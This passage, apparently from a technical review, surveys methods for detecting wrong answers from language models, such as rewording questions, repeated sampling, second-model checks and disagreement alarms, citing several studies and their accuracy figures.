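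A forecaster can be consistent and still be inaccurate. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes some of these checks. Adjusting a forecaster to make it more consistent also did not reliably make it more accurate.

A single test score can hide how much a model's answers depend on the wording of the questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions for 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but in some cases models switched between right and wrong answers on more than 23% of questions. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) alter prompts and check whether the answers relate to each other as they should. They treat a mismatch as a sign that the model has invented something.

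In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) instead put an irrelevant sentence before each question and measure how much the answers shift. Averaged over 16 models, the size of this shift separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 on simple arithmetic problems but only 0.60 on high-school statistics. It did better than repeated sampling on all six of their tests, though sometimes only slightly.

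**Repeated sampling** misses a mistake that the model keeps making. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to each question. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that such repeated errors do not become rarer in larger models, although other errors do. A detection method based on variation between answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones.

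**A second model** can catch some repeated errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests on science questions, adding another model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting one small Llama model's repeated errors from 0.73 to 0.83. Gorbett and colleagues found that a second model added nothing, but they looked only at claims that both models' probes rated true, so both probes were wrong whenever the claim was false. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model might answer correctly. One Qwen model kept repeating an error on some questions, and a larger Llama model kept making the same error on only 9.6% of them.

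*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a version that needs less computation, measuring how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. On three question sets, this detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty. But a second model that makes the same error would not assign the wrong answer a low probability.

**Disagreement alarms** go off when two models disagree too often for both to be as accurate as a tester requires. For example, if both must be at least 90% accurate, the alarm goes off when they disagree on more than 20% of questions. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this to accuracy on each type of answer.

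However, the conclusion he draws from his worked example is wrong. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. He concludes that at least one grader must be below 50% accuracy on some type of answer. But if the correct grades were 6 firsts, 16 seconds and 3 ties, both graders could have given the grades they did and still exceeded 60% on every type.

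The team's image classifiers choose one category per picture, so they can't accept both a claim and its opposite. But the team could mirror its unlabelled pictures, since mirroring doesn't change the correct category. If two classifiers both answer "dog" for a picture and "cat" for its mirror image, at least one of those shared answers is wrong. Counting these cases would give the team its own minimum for the number of shared errors, but would miss any picture for which both classifiers give the same wrong answer in both versions.
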